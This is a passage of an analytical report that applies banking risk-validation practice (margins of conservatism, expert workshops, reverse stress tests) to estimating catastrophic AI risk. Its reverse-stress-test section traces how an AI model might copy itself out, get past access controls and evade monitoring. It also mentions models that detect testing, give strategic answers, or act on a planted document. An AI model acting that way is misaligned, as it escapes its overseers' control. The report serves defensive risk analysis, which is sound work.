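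Researchers can also make a margin far too large by adding it to every input of a risk model. Suppose a model multiplies five quantities, and the uncertainty about each follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that the quantity's logarithm follows a normal distribution. If the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.8, the 90th percentile of each quantity is e^(1.28 × 0.8), or about 2.8, times its median. If a cautious team sets all five quantities at their 90th percentiles, its estimate will be about 168 times the median (2.8 to the fifth power, calculated before rounding).

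If the five quantities are independent, they are very unlikely to all be that high. The standard deviation of the logarithm of their product is 0.8 × √5, or 1.79, so the product's true 90th percentile is e^(1.28 × 1.79), about 10 times the median. The team's figure is 17 times that percentile, and the true value would exceed it in only about 1 in 480 cases. If the median risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, the team would report about 1 in 600 instead of the correct 90th percentile of about 1 in 10,000.

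But if the five quantities are perfectly correlated, the team is right that the 90th percentile is 168 times the median. The size of the margin therefore depends on how strongly the quantities are correlated, which most AI risk models do not measure.

| Correlation between the logarithms | 90th percentile ÷ median | Average ÷ median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 22 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 53 | 122 |
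| 1 | 168 | about 3,000 |

The last column shows a further problem. When the correlation is high, a few enormous values pull the average above the 90th percentile. At a correlation of 0.5, a company that reported the 90th percentile as a cautious figure would be reporting less than half the expected damage. (These multiples apply to amounts such as damage or the number of attackers, and to very small probabilities. A larger probability would soon reach its limit of 100%.)

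It is better to leave each input at its best estimate with its full range, simulate the whole risk model, and choose the margin once from the range of results. The simulation in the six-step method already produces this range. The team should run it under several assumptions about correlation and publish all the results, because the choice of correlation assumption matters most and a single run would not show its effect.

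### What margins hide and what they miss

When a risk estimate includes a margin of conservatism, readers may not be able to tell how much of it comes from evidence and how much from caution. A developer that reports a yearly risk of 1% might have a best estimate of 0.9% or 0.1%. To address this, the EBA requires banks to document every flaw, explain how they calculated each margin, and keep the three categories separate in their internal reports. An AI developer could likewise publish its best estimate beside the margin, so that critics could challenge the judgment behind each. The EBA's proposed fallback for categories A and B would probably save work but lose some of this detail.

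Margins can also distort comparisons. Suppose a company's best estimates are 2% for a catastrophic cyberattack and 1% for a biological attack. It adds one percentage point to the cyberattack estimate and four to the biological one, because its experts know less about biology. The biological attack now ranks higher, at 5% against 3%. This order is misleading if the company wants to know which attack is more likely, though it makes more sense if the company wants to be confident that neither risk exceeds a limit. The company could keep both figures, as banks do, and rank threats by the best estimates while using the figures with margins to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

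Comparisons between companies are harder to fix. A developer that searches thoroughly for flaws will find more of them and add a larger margin, so it may look more dangerous than a careless competitor. A standard minimum margin would help a little, as the EBA hopes standardisation will in category C, but developers would still have an incentive to overlook flaws unless someone independent did some of the searching.

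Adding a margin is also difficult because many AI estimates are differences. In the invented cyberattack from the previous section, expected damage was $10 million a year without AI and $28.5 million with it, an increase of $18.5 million. If a cautious analyst adds 50% to the baseline alone, the increase shrinks to $13.5 million and AI looks safer. Adding 50% to both figures gives an increase of about $27.8 million. A bank's margin always makes a borrower look riskier, but in an AI estimate, whether it is cautious to raise a figure depends on the question. The simplest solution is to add the margin to the increase.

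The most serious objection is that a margin cannot be reliably sized for scenarios that the risk model leaves out. Banks tie the margins in categories A and B to flaws or changes they have identified, and base category C on the spread of the estimate, so none of the three can measure the risk from a route to catastrophe that nobody has thought of. The estimate should be doubled if the scenarios in the model account for half the total risk, and multiplied by ten if they account for a tenth, but nothing in the model shows which is closer to the truth. A regulator could still multiply every estimate by some round number as a precaution, but it should describe this as a policy decision, because no evidence supports the particular number. The developer should also list the scenarios that its estimate covers.

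### Safety margins in the EU Code and developers' frameworks

Developers that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must already include a "safety margin", similar to a margin of conservatism, when they decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable. The margin must be appropriate for the risk and allow for uncertainty about the source of the risk (an AI model may become more capable after the assessment, for instance), the assessment (testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do) and the safeguards (somebody may get around them or switch them off).

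The first of these resembles the banks' category B, and the second resembles category A. The third has no close equivalent, because a borrower does not usually try to defeat the bank's risk model. Nothing in the list corresponds clearly to category C. The Code gives no size for the margin and no method for calculating it. Developers must describe their margins in detail in a report to the EU's AI Office, and must state the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for calling the risk acceptable would no longer hold. A reviewer can check these reports, but two developers could choose very different margins for the same risk and both say they had followed the Code.

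A bank adds its margin to a probability or a loss, whereas an AI developer's margin is likely to be a gap between the model's measured ability and the level that would be unacceptable. This is because the European Commission lets developers express a risk in words, such as "moderate", and generally requires them to define their limits by what an AI model can do.

In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind sets a margin below its capability thresholds, which it calls "critical capability levels". It does this with "alert thresholds", which are meant to give warning if a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The company calls the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level a "safety buffer", and says it may test more often or move the alert threshold if AI is progressing too fast for the buffer to be adequate.

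The threshold can also move after a model has reached it. If Google DeepMind judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may update the alert threshold as part of its response. This is reasonable if the original threshold was too cautious, but it lets the company change its margin just when the margin starts to matter. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, and an outside reviewer would want to see the evidence for the change. Banks, by comparison, reduce their category A and B margins when they have fixed the flaws that led to them.

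Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) emphasizes argument. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their AI models will not make certain catastrophes significantly more likely, and the company publishes risk reports with its own assessment of the overall risk. Anthropic says it cannot yet give highly specific details in advance about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. One threshold, for the automation of AI research, does allow for changes that have not yet appeared in the data. It can be met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that automation plausibly helped to cause. Of these, the expected doubling serves much the same purpose as the forward-looking part of category B. Otherwise, a reviewer has to judge how cautious an argument is, and Anthropic accepts that different parties may have very different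 ideas of a good risk assessment.

Developers can test a margin on capability more readily than a margin on the probability of catastrophe. The Code mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments as a consideration. A developer could review its earlier assessments and record how much higher each AI model scored after outsiders had spent months trying to get better results from it. If the score rose by no more than 12 points in 38 of 40 cases, a 12-point margin would have been enough 95% of the time. This is a form of outcomes analysis that gives results in months instead of centuries. It would validate the measurement of what an AI model can do, but translating 12 points on a benchmark into a probability of catastrophe would still depend on expert judgment.

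## Can expert scenario workshops give usable probabilities for AI catastrophes?

An AI developer still needs expert judgment to turn a model's measured ability into a probability of catastrophe. Banks also need it to estimate operational losses larger than any in their records. They get many of their numbers from scenario workshops, in which people who know a part of the business estimate how often a described disaster would happen and how much it would cost.

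### How a bank runs a workshop

Practice varies, but most workshops follow a similar order. Suppose the subject is a failure of the bank's payment system.

The risk team starts by writing a detailed scenario. For example, a faulty software update stops all customer payments for three days, the backup fails for the same reason, and the bank has to compensate customers and pay a fine. Without this detail, experts might imagine different failures, and their estimates would not be comparable.

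The team then sends the experts an evidence pack. It might contain the bank's own outages and near misses, reports of failures elsewhere, and audit findings about the backup. The pack gives everyone the same facts, and a reviewer can later see what the experts knew.

At the workshop, a facilitator asks about frequency and severity separately, so that a frightening loss does not make the event seem more likely. The experts write down how many years they expect between such failures. Then, assuming a failure has happened, they estimate a typical loss and a loss that only one failure in ten would exceed. Suppose they settle on one failure every 25 years, a typical loss of €40 million and a one-in-ten loss of €200 million.

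Someone from outside the business unit challenges these answers. They might ask why the experts chose 25 years rather than 10 or 100, or which safeguards the experts assumed would work, and they can send the estimate back.

Finally, the team compares the result with losses at other banks. If 30 similar banks had six such failures in ten years, the rate was six in 300 bank-years, or one per 50 bank-years. The experts' figure is twice as high. The bank may keep the higher figure, for example because its software is older, but it should record the reason.

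The one-in-a-thousand-year loss that a capital calculation needs comes from a curve fitted to the experts' answers, since none of them estimated it directly. A failure happens in 4% of years, so the loss exceeded in only 0.1% of years is the one that one failure in 40 exceeds. A lognormal curve through the two severity estimates gives a loss of about €470 million. A Pareto curve through the same two points, which gives more weight to extreme losses, gives €800 million.

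### Biases and controls

Psychologists have identified several ways in which people misjudge probabilities, and banks design their workshops to limit them.

| Bias | What happens | Usual control |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Experts stay close to the first number they see | Private written answers before any discussion |
| Availability | Recent or vivid events seem more likely | Evidence covering many years and other firms |
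| Overconfidence | Experts give ranges that are too narrow | Asking for the extremes before the best guess; practice questions with known answers |
| Motivational bias | Experts prefer a number that suits their department | Independent challenge; experts from several departments |
| Partition dependence | Experts spread probability over whatever categories the form lists | Repeating the question with different categories |
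| Group pressure | Junior staff follow the most senior person | Anonymous answers and a neutral facilitator |

Anchoring can especially distort estimates of tiny probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked members of the public about the risk of human extinction. According to a reader's comment under FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An FRI employee replied that the effect was probably smaller for experts and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record on short-range questions), but cited no test of this. An AI workshop could ask each question in both forms and treat a large gap as a sign that the experts have no stable estimate.

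### Why the Basel Committee withdrew the approach

Banks could once use scenarios to help set their minimum capital. Under the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA), part of the Basel II rules of 2004, a bank built its own model of operational losses from four inputs: its own losses, other banks' losses, scenarios, and indicators of its business conditions and internal controls. The bank then used the model to calculate the capital it needed to meet the 99.9% standard.

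The Basel Committee proposed withdrawing the AMA in 2016 and confirmed the decision in 2017. It replaced the approach with a standard formula based mainly on a bank's income and, unless national supervisors choose otherwise, its past losses. The Committee objected mainly that the models were too complex and that banks' methods varied too much for anyone to compare the results, which had weakened confidence in capital ratios. In the payment example, for instance, two banks whose experts gave identical answers could arrive at €470 million and €800 million because their analysts chose different curves.

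The withdrawal shows that more than ten years of use had not produced an agreed way to turn experts' answers into an estimate of a one-in-a-thousand-year loss. It is not evidence that the experts' frequencies were wrong, because the Committee did not base it on a comparison of scenario estimates with outcomes. Banks still run workshops to find weak controls, choose insurance and plan their own capital, since these uses don't require different banks' numbers to be comparable. A regulator that held several AI developers to the same maximum probability of catastrophe would need comparable numbers, and each developer would have a reason to choose the curve that gave the lowest figure.

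### Losses without probabilities

One US government exercise collects estimates of a scenario's severity but not its probability. Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, to share extreme losses between insurers and the federal government. In an annual "data call", the Treasury Department describes a hypothetical attack and asks insurers what it would cost.

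Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe this year's scenario, in which terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia and, at about the same time, attack a large cloud provider with malicious software. The Treasury specifies the location, the types of building hit and how soon the cloud service returns. Insurers estimate losses such as property damage and disability claims, then work out how much they and the government would each pay. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond.

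The insurers assume that the attack has happened, so the data call produces estimates of losses but not of probabilities. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, total losses came to more than $240 billion. If such an attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, the expected loss is about $240 million a year. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is about $2.4 million a year. The insurers' answers give no basis for choosing between these probabilities.

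Carpenter and his co-authors want the government to set up a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. They argue that insurers already know how to estimate the damage from a biological weapon or a cyberattack, whether or not AI played a part. The terrorism programme also costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. They acknowledge that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off further disasters, which would make its cost much harder to estimate than that of an attack on one group of buildings. Insurers also know most about insured losses, which would be a small part of the harm if millions of people died.

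Carpenter and colleagues also expect the discipline of underwriting to reduce the attention paid to the least plausible catastrophes. A copy of the data call seems unlikely to do this, because officials choose the scenario and do not ask insurers how likely it is. The exercise could still supply better damage figures for the six-step risk model, but the frequencies would have to come from another source.

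### Asking for the probability directly

In 2022 FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts spent four months estimating the chances of various catastrophes. They revised their forecasts in teams and wrote down their reasons, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations. An account by FRI and Rose Hadshar gives the median forecasts for AI. In these forecasts, "catastrophe" means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" includes any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

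| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so on the long-range questions they rewarded participants for correctly predicting each other's forecasts. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure had a median extinction forecast of only 0.24%, but that group was just five people. Superforecasters did better than experts overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom may have already known each other's views. Because the method measures how well participants predict the group's forecasts, it cannot show whether those forecasts are wrong.

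Who took part may also have affected the results. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a reader quoting the full study under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Many members of the effective altruism movement work on AI risk. A bank would try to avoid filling a workshop with people who already share a view of the danger.

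Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that discussion barely narrowed the gap between the two sides, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They suggest that people may look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to face an embarrassing result soon.

FRI then brought together 22 people with more extreme views. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with FRI's research director, reports the results. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptical group at 0.1%. After 50 to 100 hours each, the participants largely understood each other's arguments but had hardly converged. They also considered which events before 2030 might change their minds, but even the most informative short-term question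 would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

The worried group and the sceptics disagreed much less over a longer period. When Karger's team asked about a broader set of AI disasters during the next 1,000 years, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when a disaster might happen, which questions about 2100 alone would not have shown.

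### Later studies and their definitions

More recent studies use narrower questions or state the conditions more clearly. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly probability at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, such as matching a leading team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The survey question resembles the frequency question in a bank workshop because it fixes the size of the disaster and asks how often it would happen. Developers can also act on the results, because testers can check whether an AI model has these abilities.

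The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026. The median expert put the probability that AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Separating the two cases helps a reviewer see whether experts disagree about how fast AI will improve or about how dangerous it will be once it does. Respondents also estimated the probability of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave a higher figure than experts, 70% against 62%, so they are not more optimistic than experts about every AI risk.

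Other estimates look far higher. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's views before revising their own. MIT's summary of the results, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists 18 of 24 types of AI risk as having at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Much of the difference comes from the study's definition of a catastrophe, which could mean more than a million deaths, but also $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms or privacy.

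The format may also have raised the estimates. For each risk, experts spread their probability over five levels of harm, with "catastrophic" at the top. An expert who had no idea and divided it evenly would put 20% on catastrophe. Banks try to control this effect, called partition dependence. Combining the risks gives another check. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, the probability of at least one would be 85%. If all 18 described the same event, it would be 10%. A facilitator could show experts both figures and ask whether they believe either.

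### How to combine the answers

A regulator that wants one number has to pool these forecasts, and the choice of pooling rule can change the result as much as another round of discussion. For the tournament's extinction medians of 3% and 0.38%, the arithmetic mean is (3 + 0.38) / 2, or 1.7%, and the geometric mean is √(3 × 0.38), or 1.1%. If the highest acceptable risk were 1.5%, AI would exceed it under the arithmetic mean but not under the geometric mean.

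| | Tournament medians (3% and 0.38%) | Follow-up groups (25% and 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.7% | 12.6% |
| Geometric mean | 1.1% | 1.6% |

These calculations give each group equal weight. In the tournament, 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts answered the extinction question. Weighting each group's median by its size lowers the arithmetic mean to 1.0% and the geometric mean to 0.6%.

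The right rule for combining estimates depends on why people disagree. If one of two groups is right and each is equally likely to be that group, the probability of extinction is the arithmetic mean of their estimates. The geometric mean makes more sense if both groups are estimating the same number and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The tournament looks more like a disagreement between two views of the world, which favours the arithmetic mean. But the arithmetic mean gives a lot of influence to anyone who exaggerates. If nine people say 0.1% and one says 50%, the average is about 5.1%.

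A workshop should therefore choose its pooling rule before anyone sees the answers, and publish the individual estimates beside the pooled one. For the follow-up groups, the pooled estimate varies by a factor of eight depending on the rule, so it reflects the choice of rule more than the risk.

### Does skill on ordinary questions carry over?

Forecasters are well calibrated if events to which they give a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. Organisers can test this with questions whose answers they already know or will soon learn. If an expert gives 90% ranges for 20 quantities, about 18 of the ranges should contain the true value. If only 11 do, the expert is overconfident. Some elicitation methods, including one developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, then give more weight to experts who were well calibrated and gave narrow ranges.

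Testing forecasters on many questions is faster than waiting for a bank to fail, because a forecaster can answer hundreds in a year. But testing very small probabilities still takes hundreds of questions, for the same reason that ruling out a yearly failure risk of 1 in 100 takes around 300 years without a failure.

Forecasting skill seems to last within a familiar kind of question. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, describe a growing body of research in which accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate, and their own data come from a geopolitical tournament. For catastrophe questions, however, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warn in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes for the long-run outcome are hard to find. Luke Muehlhauser found no good data on whether short-range skill extends to long-range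 questions, according to his literature review cited in the essay *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares participants' accuracy on them with their views of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the forecasters' accuracy gives no reason to prefer 3% over 0.38%, or the reverse. The comparison does not measure skill on catastrophe questions, because none of those has a known answer yet.

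Both groups underestimated AI progress, an error that matters for AI risk, and superforecasters underestimated it more than experts did. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts.

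A bank that found a bias like this would correct the estimate before adding a margin. The tournament allows a rough correction, because Hadshar and FRI also report forecasts that assume a particular level of progress. Superforecasters who answered a later survey had put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.225%. When told to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply, or to transform society as deeply, would arrive by 2070, they raised it to 1%. Experts went from 2% to 6%. Someone who now considers such AI nearly certain by then should start from 1% and 6%. This corrects for the forecasters' view of progress but does not test their view of the danger.

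On the questions with known answers, pooling all the forecasts by taking their median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. But the pooled forecasts did not beat a simple rule that extended current trends. There is no trend to extend for an AI catastrophe, and pooling cannot remove a mistake that most participants share.

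On this evidence, a workshop's probability of catastrophe is too weak to show that a developer has met a strict numerical limit. It can still be useful for choosing between safeguards, provided the same safeguard performs better under both the high and low estimates. Experts' answers about particular steps, such as how often an attacker gets past a filter, are easier to trust because people can test them.

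### Panels simulated by AI models

Human experts are scarce and expensive, so some researchers ask AI models to play them. Quarks and colleagues at SaferAI tested this on cybersecurity risks in a 2025 study. Jackson and colleagues credit the study with showing that simulated experts can give coherent estimates that move in plausible directions, but say that nobody has yet shown the estimates to be accurate. Barrett and colleagues got less orderly results from the same approach in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the study of nine cyberattack scenarios. Human experts' estimates implied that risk rose steadily as the AI model being assessed became able to do harder tasks, while simulated experts' estimates sometimes implied that it fell.

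Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested simulated expert panels on questions with known answers. They gave an AI model five expert roles, showed it AI agents' scores on cybersecurity benchmarks with one score hidden, and asked it to estimate the hidden score. For the two most advanced models they used, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points from guessing the average of the other agents' scores.

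The panels' estimates of their own uncertainty were much worse. Their plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading the ranges as calibrated confidence intervals. A risk model that used these ranges as inputs could greatly understate the probability of a catastrophe. The panels differed most from human experts on distant forecasts and on quantities with no upper limit, both of which are common in estimates of catastrophic risk.

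Another objection is that the method is circular, because the AI models supplying the estimates are built in much the same way as those being assessed. Five invented experts played by one AI model share its training, so their agreement is weak evidence. If that model's developers overlooked a danger, the model may overlook it too. Jackson and colleagues add that more capable models may recognise when they are part of a risk assessment and could then give biased or strategic answers.

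The objection is weaker for a hidden benchmark score, because the estimate can be checked against the true score. It is strongest for loss of control, where the estimator could be the kind of system that people fear losing control of, and there is no outcome to check its estimate against. Using AI models from several developers would reduce shared mistakes, but not those common to the whole industry. Jackson and her co-authors recommend combining simulated estimates with human oversight. A team could have the AI panel draft the hundreds of routine inputs in a large risk model, and have its few human experts work on the inputs that change the result most.

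## What would a reverse stress test of an AI developer show?

Experts can only estimate the probability of a scenario that somebody has thought of. Banks use reverse stress tests to look for others. In an ordinary stress test, a bank starts with a scenario, such as a deep recession, and calculates how much capital it would lose. In a reverse test, it starts with the loss and looks for scenarios that could cause it.

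New Zealand's banks ran reverse stress tests in 2024, which Adams-Kane (2024) describes in *Exploring vulnerabilities through reverse stress testing*. Each bank chose a plausible scenario that suited its own business, ran it through its risk model, and made it milder or harsher until the result was close to the target. Several banks found that a combination of events was the most likely cause of a fall below their minimum capital.

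### The ECB's 2026 exercise

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. In 2026 it had 110 of them carry out a reverse stress test on geopolitical risk and published the results in *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks*.

Every bank had to find a geopolitical scenario that would cut its main capital ratio by at least 300 basis points, or three percentage points. This ratio is the bank's highest-quality capital divided by its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. For example, a bank with €16 billion of this capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 16%. If its risk-weighted assets stayed the same, it would need a scenario in which it lost at least €3 billion.

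The ECB based the figure on past crises. Over the previous 15 to 20 years, the median fall in years when an EU banking sector lost capital was around 225 to 250 basis points. That period includes the global financial crisis and the euro area's debt crisis. A fall of 300 basis points is therefore somewhat worse than a typical bad year, but not extreme. About a fifth of the banks chose a higher target.

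Banks could not assume any support that governments had not already approved, because the ECB thinks a prudent bank should not count on an extraordinary rescue. They could assume central banks would change interest rates.

The scenarios varied widely. Common triggers included military conflicts, broken supply chains, sanctions, political instability and cyberattacks. About a quarter of the banks named a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Pielichata (2026) reports in *Crisis?*, an article for the trade publication Risk.net, that some banks concentrated mainly on tariffs. The ECB notes that it asked each bank for the scenario most relevant to its business, not the most likely one. Leaving out the Middle East was therefore not necessarily a mistake, but a bank that did so could learn nothing about that danger from its test.

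Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to reach the target. A bank that has to assume a statistically implausible shock may be very safe, but the ECB worries that its risk model may not be sensitive enough to adverse conditions. The exercise is useful for validation because a reviewer can notice this problem without waiting for a crisis.

The ECB also found that some banks' scenario descriptions did not match their calculated losses. Some simulated losses had no clear connection to the loans most exposed to geopolitical events. Some risk models produced unexpected results, such as lower losses on loans. Several banks lost a lot of capital in their scenarios but had hardly any more trouble raising cash, although the two problems have occurred together in past crises.

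Finally, many banks planned to save themselves in the same way, with 59% planning to suspend or cut dividends, 50% to reduce or stop new business, and 40% to sell loans or other assets. Each plan looks reasonable for one bank, but if two-fifths of the banks try to sell at once, buyers will be scarce and prices will fall. A bank could not see this from its own results, but the ECB could because it had collected every bank's results.

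### Running an AI risk model backwards

A reviewer can apply the ECB's check on severity to a quantitative AI risk model. In the earlier hypothetical cyberattack, expected damage with AI is $28.5 million a year. The reviewer could set a target of $1 billion a year and calculate how much each input would have to change, with the others held fixed, to reach it.

| Input | Estimate with AI | Value needed for $1 billion |
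|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 120 | About 4,200 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 6 | About 210 |
| Probability of success | 18% | Impossible (over 600%) |
| Damage per success | $220,000 | $7.7 million |

Even if every attempt succeeded, the damage would be only $158 million. If a developer tested only whether its AI model made attacks more likely to succeed, no result could raise this estimate to $1 billion.

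This result may mean that attacks of this kind cannot do so much damage, or that the risk model leaves out a way they could. For instance, one flaw in widely used software might let an attacker harm thousands of organisations, but the $220,000 estimate comes from attacks on one organisation at a time. The reviewer would then ask the team to separately model attacks that hit many organisations at once. This check can expose a gap that varying each input within its plausible range would miss.

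### Designing the test for a developer

Many AI developers have no quantitative risk model to run backwards, but they can still assume a failure and work out what could cause it. The following example concerns loss of control.

The first task is to **choose the failure**. Suppose the failure is that a copy of the developer's most capable AI model runs for 30 days on computers outside the company, and the company cannot switch it off. This could lead to a catastrophe but is not yet one, just as a bank that loses 300 basis points is not yet bankrupt. The description is also specific enough for people to agree on whether the failure has happened, unlike a phrase such as "loss of control".

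Next, the team **traces back the necessary conditions**. Here there are four:

1. Someone or something tries to move the AI model out. This could be a person or the AI model itself.
2. The attempt gets past the access controls, through either a technical flaw or an account with too many permissions.
3. Nobody stops it in time, because the monitoring system misses it or because staff respond too slowly to an alert.
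4. Computers elsewhere run the copy for 30 days.

Engineers draw this kind of reasoning as a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the failure and branches down to its causes. It marks whether a failure needs all of the causes below it or only one. Here the failure needs all four conditions, and each of the first three can happen in two ways. That gives eight routes to the failure (2 × 2 × 2), each made up of four events.

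The team then lists the safeguards it assumes will work. Some are easy to miss because they are so familiar. For example, the team might take it for granted that someone will read an alert at three in the morning.

It must also **rule out an outside rescue**. The developer could not assume a government would seize the computers or a rival would help find the copy. Under a rule like the ECB's, it could count help already arranged, such as a signed agreement with a cloud provider to shut down a stray copy. A sensible rule would also require the two companies to have practised the shutdown.

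The team then **looks for safeguards that share a cause of failure**. An intruder who took over a senior administrator's account might be able to copy the AI model, get past the access controls and turn off the monitoring. That one event would meet the first three conditions, so a route that seemed to need four events would need only two. Safeguards can also share a weakness without any intruder. If the developer builds its monitoring system from the same AI model that the system monitors, both may miss the same problems. If the model can detect when it is being tested, its good behaviour in safety tests and the monitor's success in catching it may both be misleading.

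Shared causes of failure can matter more than the quality of each safeguard. Suppose three safeguards each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in 1,000. If a single cause disables all of them one time in 50, and each still fails one time in ten overall, they fail together just over 2% of the time, or about 20 times as often.

Last, the team **decides what evidence would show that each condition is approaching**. It should write this down in advance, along with what it will do if the evidence appears.

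| Condition | Safeguard assumed to work | Evidence that the condition is getting closer |
|---|---|---|
| An attempt to move the AI model out | Safety training; staff vetting | The AI model tries to get around restrictions in tests; more attempted break-ins |
| The attempt gets past access controls | Limited permissions; separation of systems | Testers get through more often; more accounts gain access |
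| Nobody stops it in time | Automated monitoring; staff on call | The monitor misses more planted test events; staff take longer to respond |
| Outside computers run the copy | Agreements with cloud providers | Providers are slow in drills; the AI model needs less hardware to run |

Most of this evidence comes from tests and drills that a developer can repeat every month. It can show that an assumption behind an estimate of catastrophic risk is no longer true, though it cannot validate the estimate itself. If a developer's risk model assumes that its monitor catches 99% of attempts, and the monitor catches only 80% of planted attempts, the developer should change the estimate straight away.

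A regulator could learn more by giving several developers the same failure scenario and comparing their answers. It might find that they all rely on the same few cloud providers to shut down a stray copy of a model, or on the same small group of security specialists to investigate. If one flaw affected several developers at once, those providers or specialists might be unable to help them all. Banks would face a similar problem if they all tried to sell their loans in the same week.

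### Tracing backwards from harm to society

AI researchers already use backward tracing. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method developed for nuclear power and spaceflight. It describes a path to harm with six elements, illustrated with an AI system that looks up answers in a library of documents.

The path starts with a feature of the system, here its ability to take in outside documents. This creates a hazard, because an attacker could plant a misleading document. In an intermediate step, the system adds the document to its library. The danger spreads when the system later retrieves the document and acts on it. This leads to a final hazard, in which the system sends private data to the wrong person. The path ends with the area of life that is harmed, here people's privacy and security.

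A team can trace such a path forwards from what the AI model can do, or backwards from the harm. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of mass manipulation, which would require advanced psychological modelling, which in turn would require sophisticated reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour. They use the backward search partly to check whether the forward one was complete.

The ECB began with damage to one company, while Wisakanto and her co-authors begin with damage to society, so the path they trace extends well beyond the developer. The 30-day failure would be only an intermediate step, and the team would also have to ask what the copy could do in those 30 days and who would be harmed. This is closer to what an estimate of catastrophic risk needs. The banks' version adds two useful rules, the ban on outside rescue and the comparison of rescue plans between companies. A developer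 could combine the two methods by starting from the harm to society and applying the ECB's rules once the path reaches its own safeguards.

Wisakanto and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with fault trees. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and other parts and combine their failure rates, but they cannot easily do this with a modern AI model. The model may also fail by a route that nobody drew. The eight routes in the example are the ones the team thought of, and there may be others.

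Researchers at Google DeepMind describe a narrower search of the same kind in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Testers identify a property on which the argument for an AI model's safety depends, then look for a case where the property does not hold. In the example, they might look for attempts to leave that the monitor would not detect, contrary to the safety argument. The researchers warn that such tests are better at finding weaknesses than at guaranteeing safety, since there may be an attack that the testers did not know about. A reverse stress test has the same limit. It may find a plausible route to failure, which is a strong reason to act, but an unsuccessful search is only weak evidence of safety.

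### Conditions without probabilities

A reverse stress test, like the US terrorism data call, produces no probabilities. Grünbichler (2026), in *The ECB's geopolitical stress test needs a price*, argues that only a market can price insurance against geopolitical losses, and that no such market exists. Wisakanto and her co-authors estimate probabilities in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact figures. A developer could also ask an expert workshop to estimate how likely its routes are, but the results would have all the weaknesses of other expert estimates.

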